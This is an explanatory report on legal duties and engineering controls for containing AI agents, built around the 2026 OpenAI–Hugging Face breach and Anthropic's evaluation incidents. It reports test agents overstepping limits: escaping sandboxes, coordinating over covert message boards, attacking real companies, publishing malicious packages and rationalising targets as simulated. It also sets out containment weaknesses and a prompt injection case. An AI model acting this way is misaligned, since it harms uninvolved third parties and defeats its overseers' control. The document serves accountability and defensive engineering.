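# Legal duties and engineering standards for containing AI systems: when containment is insufficient

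## What containment is, and which kinds of law apply to it

Containment means the technical and organisational controls that limit what an AI system can reach and change. It became a pressing practical problem with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models that act over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, and Meta and Google followed with similar disclosures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Legislators wrote most computer intrusion law with human intruders in mind, and security standards for agents are new, so it remains unsettled what care these companies owed and to whom.

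After an intrusion of this sort, the victim wants to know who will pay for the damage and the clean-up. A regulator has to establish whether the company broke a rule that applied to it on that day, and whether it had to report the intrusion to anyone. An engineer wants to know which control should have stopped the agent and why it failed. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A control can plainly fail even though no regulator has a rule against the failure and the victim has no claim. A company with good controls can also have to report a failure that nobody would call careless.

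### How an agent acts, and where an operator can limit it

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a program around the model reads that text for requests to use a tool, carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. This cycle can run for hours without human involvement. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also lists memory, outside data sources and planning routines as parts of an agent. It notes that some agents start other agents to handle pieces of a task. Because the model can access files and websites only through the surrounding software, an operator can restrict an agent without changing the model. The operator may be the developer, which trains the model and decides how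 to test and release it, or a deployer, which uses the system in its own work or services.

There are four places to apply a restriction, and the most basic is the machine. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which code or an agent runs without access to outside systems, though developers often leave deliberate openings in it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox of its coding agent as two boundaries, one around the files the agent can read or change and one around the network. Anthropic built a stricter version for office workers, who cannot be expected to judge code. In that version, the agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user has chosen to share. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this isolation also prevented customers' security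 software from monitoring the agent.

An operator can set an outbound network control, a rule enforced outside the agent that limits which destinations it can contact. OpenAI's test environment used this approach before the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, the environment gave agents a usable computer and controlled the network boundary separately from the container they ran in. Such controls usually take the form of a list of approved addresses, which does not distinguish between safe and harmful uses of the same address. In one case that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led an agent to send a user's documents to an attacker's account at an approved address. The control allowed the transfer because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now regards approving an address as permitting everything that anyone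 can do there.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a computer system and so give access to it. Under the principle of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The agencies' guidance gives the example of a calendar assistant that breaks this principle because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The agencies advise giving every agent its own identity and keys, so that an operator can trace its actions and withdraw its access without affecting anyone else's. It is better still to keep a credential out of the sandbox altogether, because the agent then has no key to leak or misuse.

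The remaining place is the approval and monitoring of actions. A person can approve each step, but people tire of it. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Putting the agent in a sandbox cut requests by 84%. An automated reviewer that the company added later misses roughly 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task.

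Monitoring comes after approval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes between the monitoring system surfacing suspicious activity and an alert. For the gravest alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. Although half an hour is quick for a security team, an agent can do a lot in that time. Monitoring on this timetable can shorten an intrusion but will often be too late to prevent one. It also uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

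None of these restrictions is reliable alone. This is the reason for defence in depth, which uses several independent controls so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. Two barriers that rely on the same software count as one, because they can fail together. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI rebuilt its research networks, aiming to ensure that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service would open a route to the internet.

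### A limit outside the model and an instruction to it

The measures described so far work whether or not the model follows instructions. A developer can also tell the model to stay within the test network, or train it to stay within such limits, but these protections work only if the model complies. Much of the later argument about reasonable care depends on this difference.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, observes that a language model draws no inherent line between instructions and data. It receives both as text and predicts what text comes next. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants a command in a web page or an email, and the model may follow it. Older kinds of injection attack can be prevented by making the database treat a piece of input only as data. David C doubts that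 language models will ever have an equivalent defence, and advises designers to limit what the system can do by using safeguards that do not depend on a model.

His point about attackers also applies to a developer's own instructions. "Do not leave this network" is more text, and it competes with the text that sets the task. The Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

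Training and instructions alone cannot be relied on to contain a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did well on a standard test of prompt injection, where attacks succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5 to 6% of cases when attackers could adapt over 100 tries. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a harmful request into the company's coding agent, and in 24 of 25 runs the agent sent secret credentials to an outside address. The request came from the legitimate user, so the model had no reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

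An instruction still has legal value as evidence of what the developer meant the agent to do, which matters wherever liability depends on intent. It is probably weaker evidence that the developer took care, at least where the developer could have enforced the same limit from outside the agent at modest cost.

### Three situations that look alike

These events, all of which newspapers describe as an AI "going rogue", fall into three legal groups, depending on what the agent had permission to do and from whom.

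In an escape from testing, the developer tried to keep the agent away from outside systems and failed. This usually happens during a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, often run with the model's usual safeguards switched off to show its full ability. The developer chose the model, the task and the environment, and no customer gave any instructions. The victim typically has no contract with the developer to rely on. The model may also never have been on sale, which makes it hard to apply statutes whose duties begin with a product's release. Criminal liability is also hard to establish, because nobody at the company told the agent to enter another network. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended it.

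An agent with permitted internet access presents a different problem when it crosses a barrier on a third party's site, because no sandbox has failed. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 was of this type. A much smaller case involved an Australian gym's booking system. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant, asked to book classes, altered the system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the change. In its notice on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such behaviour more likely, and advised people to keep a human reviewing and approving what agents do.

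On 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court partly answered the question of who enters the site in such a case, the user or the company behind the agent. The dispute, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned an AI shopping assistant that worked inside customers' Amazon accounts. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the question one of first impression, meaning that no earlier decision had settled it. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the customer, with the assistant's help, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and Perplexity had not. Much of the ruling depended on how the assistant was engineered. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant's traffic passed through the customer's own computer and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges left room for a different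 result where an agent has more autonomy or communicates with the site more directly.

According to the JOLT Digest, the lower court had reached the opposite result by distinguishing the customer's consent from Amazon's permission. The appeals court decided the case on the meaning of "access", so its ruling gives little support to a developer whose agent runs on the developer's own machines and does something no user asked for.

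The last group covers an agent that misuses access its owner gave it. The Five Eyes guidance describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing, with broad rights over payments, email and contracts, and reviews those rights only at the start. A criminal takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's powers. The approvals look normal in the logs because a trusted identity made them. An agent can also misuse its access without a criminal's involvement. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. In both cases the agent was allowed to use the system, and the owner often suffers most of the loss. The dispute is then likely to concern the owner's contract with its supplier, or its duties to the customers whose data the agent could reach.

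One incident can belong to more than one group. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, then used credentials they found exposed on the internet to enter other companies' services.

### The kinds of rule, and who enforces them

Voluntary standards are the most detailed source on containment but have the least legal force. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of the six authors of the Five Eyes guidance, presented that guidance as a set of recommendations, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. However, a customer can write a standard into a contract, and a court can consult one when deciding what a careful company would have done. Developers also publish standards for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety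 experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary, while the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have some such policy.

Regulatory statutes directly require developers or deployers to assess risks, publish a safety plan, or report serious incidents, and each law sets its own threshold for what is serious. The AI Act is the broadest, and California has a narrower statute for developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models in internal use, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The words "in some cases" matter because test escapes happen before release. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and California's attorney general enforces the state law. Neither statute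 gives the victim of an intrusion its own claim for damages.

Data security law requires organisations that hold health records or financial data to protect them, whether the threat is a burglar, a careless employee or an AI agent. In the United States, sector regulators enforce these duties, often alongside state attorneys general. In Europe, enforcement is mainly the job of data protection authorities. Because the duty falls on whoever holds the data, an organisation whose systems are breached by an AI agent may have to answer questions about its own defences.

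Computer crime law punishes the intrusion itself. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and thereby obtaining information. Federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases, usually after an investigation by the FBI or the Secret Service. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law-firm advisory from July 2026, found no criminal case yet about an agent that hacked on its own. Victims can also sue the violator within two years if they meet one of several thresholds, most often losses of at least $5,000 in a year. But the statute bars civil claims under it for the negligent design of software, so a victim who blames a badly built sandbox must sue under other law.

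Mostly that means civil liability, which injured parties enforce for themselves in court. Contract will serve where the two sides had one. Between strangers the usual claim is negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom care was owed. It has four elements:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell short of what a reasonable person or company would have done in its position.
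- Causation: the breach led to the harm, and the link between them is close enough for the law to recognise.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

Unlike negligence, strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, mixed the two when he compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Leaving the cage unlocked supports a claim of negligence, but under the traditional common-law rule, a tiger's keeper is liable for the injuries it causes even if the lock was excellent. Whether any court would treat an AI agent the same way is an open question. Congress could also settle the question by statute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed giving them one.

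## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a sandbox that failed after earlier warnings

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Much about this escape is now public, mainly because OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a dated table of events. The report also shows that agents had already reached the internet from OpenAI's research systems in May, through the same internal service, and that an internal team had noticed.

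### The test environment and the missing safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave each agent its own container, an isolated software environment with a command line and tools for installing software packages, but no direct connection to the internet. Agents requested packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own systems, which fetched them from outside. This setup reduced the agents' contact with the internet and made installation more reliable. Many research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

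Two models took part in the intrusion. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents and never meant to release. A version of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards played a smaller part.

OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking work in its commercial products. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability, which is a fair reason to leave out the classifiers, since a test with them on would partly measure the classifiers. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitors of model reasoning, which examine the text a model writes while working on a problem, did not run on these evaluations either. Such monitoring need not reduce what a model can do, so the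 purpose of the test gave no obvious reason to omit it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work because they can combine strong models with tools and network access. A hacking test without the classifiers would seem to belong in the same category.

The agents also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI supplies with its commercial models. In a test after the incident, adding them reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. These safeguards are easy to add, but they depend on the model's compliance. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if only a small fraction still tried to attack infrastructure, that could have been several agents.

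### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

The early escapes began with tasks that agents had no proper way to finish. On 8 May, a training task referred to online files that the agent could not reach, and the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, which let them communicate even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The shared credential already let them write files to the service, so they did not need to break anything to leave notes.

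By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to use its internet connection. That day, other agents in an unrelated workload with filtered web access created a repository on Hugging Face using credentials that its users had left exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that activity to the July intrusion. Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access. The report and accompanying blog post do not identify the team or say whom it told.

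Agents also used at least one outside website in a similar way. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that in June, agents exchanged posts on a wiki while its administrator was deleting their pages. Some of the posts were about getting around sandbox restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the episode and called it misalignment, meaning that the agents acted against their developer's intentions.

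On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory through another flaw. The next day a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. The report gives no reason for this advice. Stopping the run then was probably the best opportunity to prevent the intrusion, because the responders had a largely correct diagnosis two weeks before agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine.

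The activity continued until Artifactory failed under the load late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an account that agents had created and other evidence that the agents had administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The company also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw it knew about and reported that flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

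The leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They therefore repaired a compromised server, which was reasonable given what they knew. Someone who also had the May and June observations would have seen agents repeatedly using one service to get around their restrictions. Agents could still reach the rebuilt Artifactory, which could still reach the internet.

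### The second escape and the attack

The repair lasted about a day. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service, and later that day they set up a new message board in it. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network control refused the connection as intended, but the agent then got out through Artifactory by exploiting further weaknesses in the service.

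METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best source on what the agents did next. METR evaluates AI models, and its two investigators worked at OpenAI's offices with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned work to others on a large scale.

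Unsolved tasks seem to have driven much of this. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and the ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board and take part. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more computation for their reasoning than its customers can buy.

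The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI initially said that they had broken in to obtain test solutions, but METR found that agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. From reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, and OpenAI now accepts that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

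Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside the task. One wrote that its instructions covered the exploit target and not Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part. Any limits the models had learned in training were too uneven to contain a group of this size.

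On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents combined credentials with previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, and ran their first command on one of its production machines. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker, a machine that processes datasets, to administrator-level access across several clusters, by which time it was the weekend.

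### The extent of the harm

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 production workers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform. They also took users' private data, including a 731 MB file from another security benchmark, and copied some private data into public datasets.

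Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on the platform, and reports that its published software packages were clean. Other developers build on what they download there, so tampering could have spread the intrusion to many more victims. Agents did alter one private code repository, but the change never reached production.

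Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. It first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model, which it could download and run on its own machines.

OpenAI reported on 28 July that agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few accounts during other evaluations. Agents relayed traffic through one of the four accounts, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. According to the August report, agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The report also describes agents using exposed credentials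 to store stolen data and attack files in a user's account on an unnamed service. Most of these third parties had no part in the test and no relationship with OpenAI that would have led them to expect it.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it announced the incident on 16 July, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model had powered it. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

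OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after agents had begun a separate attack on OpenAI's internal systems. A monitoring tool had detected unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the intervening five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI has said customer data was not affected.

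Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Its monitoring had not detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI discovered its responsibility nine days after the first command ran on a Hugging Face machine, partly because agents went on to attack OpenAI as well.

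### Why the containment failed

OpenAI emphasises that agents exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about. Operators cannot patch such flaws, but they can control what an attacker gains by finding one. Here, a flaw in Artifactory gave access to the internet. By 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had held administrator rights over Artifactory for more than a week. It could not have predicted the next flaw, but it had good reason to expect that agents would look for one. Cutting the service off from the internet and stocking it in advance with approved packages would have closed this route, though it would have hindered research somewhat. After the July intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment.

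The shared credential made the problem worse by letting agents from separate tests write to the same place and by giving agents a starting point from which they obtained administrator rights in June. A shared credential also makes it harder to attribute actions to a particular agent. Removing the credential on 5 and 6 July did not restore isolation, because the rebuilt service still let agents create messages without logging in. METR's understanding is that Artifactory's makers did not design it to keep different users' activity apart. If so, OpenAI was relying on Artifactory for a kind of separation that it did not offer.

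The people handling the July outage also did not know that an internal team had seen disallowed internet access in May, or that responders had identified the message board in June. OpenAI observes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. That plausibly explains why nobody put the reports together. It is a less convincing explanation for why the responders on duty on 27 June let the run continue, since they understood roughly what the agents were doing.

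OpenAI also had no quick way to stop a whole class of test. It did not block ExploitGym completely until 20 July. Staff reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The company's remedies include a tool to find and halt evaluations by type of task or agent, which suggests that responders had been doing this piecemeal.

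The delay after May may have done further harm, because the model that drove the July attack had been in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses and were sometimes rewarded for solutions they reached that way. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats this as one of the report's main findings. A hole in a training environment lets an agent out and can also teach the model to look for holes, so a late repair is worse there than in an ordinary office network.

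### OpenAI's explanation and its remedies

In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. All of these contributed, but "unexpected" is hard to justify, because OpenAI's agents had met impossible tasks, persisted and left one another messages during the preceding two months.

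OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August also differ in how much they concede. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they should have. The blog post's wording would be more helpful to a claimant in negligence.

On 20 July the company blocked all outbound network access from research workloads of this kind and required them to run in virtual machines. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It has since allowed work to resume case by case, under two separate layers of network isolation. Neither the workloads nor the services around them should be able to change their own network limits. Reasoning monitors now cover all training and evaluation that involve tools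 for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates the system's effectiveness, since the company refined its monitors during the investigation to recognise the agents' behaviour. The estimate also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, but they did not act on one on 27 June.

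The new arrangements failed their first test in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run sent questions to a public chatbot, though it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It got out through a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups. The incident did far less harm than July's, but again a supporting service could reach the internet when the agent could not. The agent bypassed the restriction even though the training already penalised doing so.

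Monitoring raised an alert this time, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August rule for its most serious alerts allowed 30 minutes.

After this, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe, was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the escape. Using independent safeguards in this way is defence in depth, and the company had described much the same principle a month earlier.

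According to Business Standard, the pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more security testing. In August, OpenAI had already promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also said it was investing in automated tests that use its own models to probe the isolation continuously. The rules may matter more than the tests, because in both June and September much of the difficulty was deciding whether to stop.

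### What remains undisclosed

Outsiders complained about OpenAI's disclosure from the start. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. At the end of July, Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page analysis with OpenAI's short update in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's statement of 21 July had called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the warnings in May and June.

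The August report answered part of this criticism. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found it less technical than Hugging Face's analysis and noted that it omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, which would show whether OpenAI told them to stay inside the test environment. Forlini also criticised the report for leaving out the agents' messages, though OpenAI's blog post of the same day reproduces several of them.

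METR's independent review does not fill the most important gap. The public account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and why they let the tests continue, still comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. None of this casts much doubt on METR's findings about the agents.

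OpenAI says it is still reviewing those decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena the week the article appeared, and that attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve its internal records.

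## Anthropic's test range: a sandbox that was connected to the internet by mistake

The Anthropic models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 already had an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through an internal service to reach the internet. The Anthropic models were taking hacking tests that an outside contractor had built, and Anthropic had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three intrusions. On 9 September, the company added a fourth and judged its models' behaviour much more harshly.

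### How Anthropic found the intrusions

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified six runs, which it counts as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. On 27 July it notified the contractor and two of the three affected organisations, but could not reach the third. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

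Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR. It contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude, its own model, review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The result is more reassuring than the July one, though it also relied on a model's judgement.

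Lesser cases became public in October. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports attempts to break into or meddle with federal, state and local sites during other evaluations. In one case, a small model that had been told to perform example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic has dropped some of these tests and moved others to offline copies.

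### The four intrusions

Each of the seven runs was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the flag is on another machine in a test network. In each run, a single instance of the model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its commercial models, but the models kept their safety training.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the contractor had given a fictional one the same name. After its attack on the intended target failed, the model found the real company's website and attacked that instead. Across four runs, it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the run Anthropic examined most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses, pulled their chat histories and deleted a user account, a detail missing from the July disclosure. That run ended when the company's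 system stopped responding. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 was targeting a fictional company when it published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It expected the company to install the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database. Early on, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, and later mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

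The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched for the target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's systems with basic, well-known techniques. It had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

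In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it gained administrator access to a stranger's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

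The trouble began when the proper route to the flag was closed or the model could not find it, as with OpenAI's agents and their unsolved tasks. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run, this time with a working way to abandon the task and a promise of no penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of the target disappearing.

### The contractor and the open connection

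The contractor was Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv formerly known as Pattern Labs, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and elsewhere in the same post to a misconfiguration that neither had noticed. These explanations differ slightly, because a misconfiguration is a wrong setting, while a misunderstanding suggests that each company had its own idea of what the other had arranged. In their July and August accounts, neither company says who was supposed to close the connection or who was supposed to check it.

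Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, attributes the shared company name to "human oversight". Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known website. Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. If some of its environments were connected on purpose, its staff might not have found an open connection odd. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. That account fits the Opus 4.7 intrusions, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each incident, so the shared name cannot explain the other incidents.

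Either company could have found the fault by trying to contact an outside address from inside the environment before the first run. Without that test, the operator knows only that the environment was meant to be isolated. Finding the consequences afterwards is much harder. They appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular says the harmful behaviour usually began hundreds of turns into a run, in logs that are full of attacks by design. The contractor typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which left little time to read logs and made a quick check at the start more valuable.

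Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", meaning the configuration of the environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Anthropic now asks outside testers to do the following:

- keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
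- have the model under test probe the sandbox for weaknesses first, under close supervision;
- confirm that each task can be solved;
- monitor runs live, and end any that leave their permitted scope.

Irregular, for its part, plans to document the set-up and assumptions of each test with its customers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that this was a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The shared contractor matters, but Anthropic wrote the inaccurate prompt, chose to run the models without their usual safeguards and supplied the command that failed when Opus 4.6 tried to stop. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible for an engineering review, but it doesn't settle how Anthropic and the contractor would divide any damages.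 The victims had no contract with either company, so they would depend on negligence law, including its rules on hiring others for dangerous work.

### Limits that depended on the model

Anthropic's prompt stated that there was no internet access, but it did not instruct the models to stay off the internet or limit where they could look for the flag. Once that statement was false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

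Better prompt wording helps, but its effect can fade. In one experiment, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to its harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three turns came after the reminder. These replays began when the model was already off course, so a clear limit at the outset might have worked better. Even so, a prompt alone is a weak safeguard over a run as long as the original, which lasted 1,881 actions.

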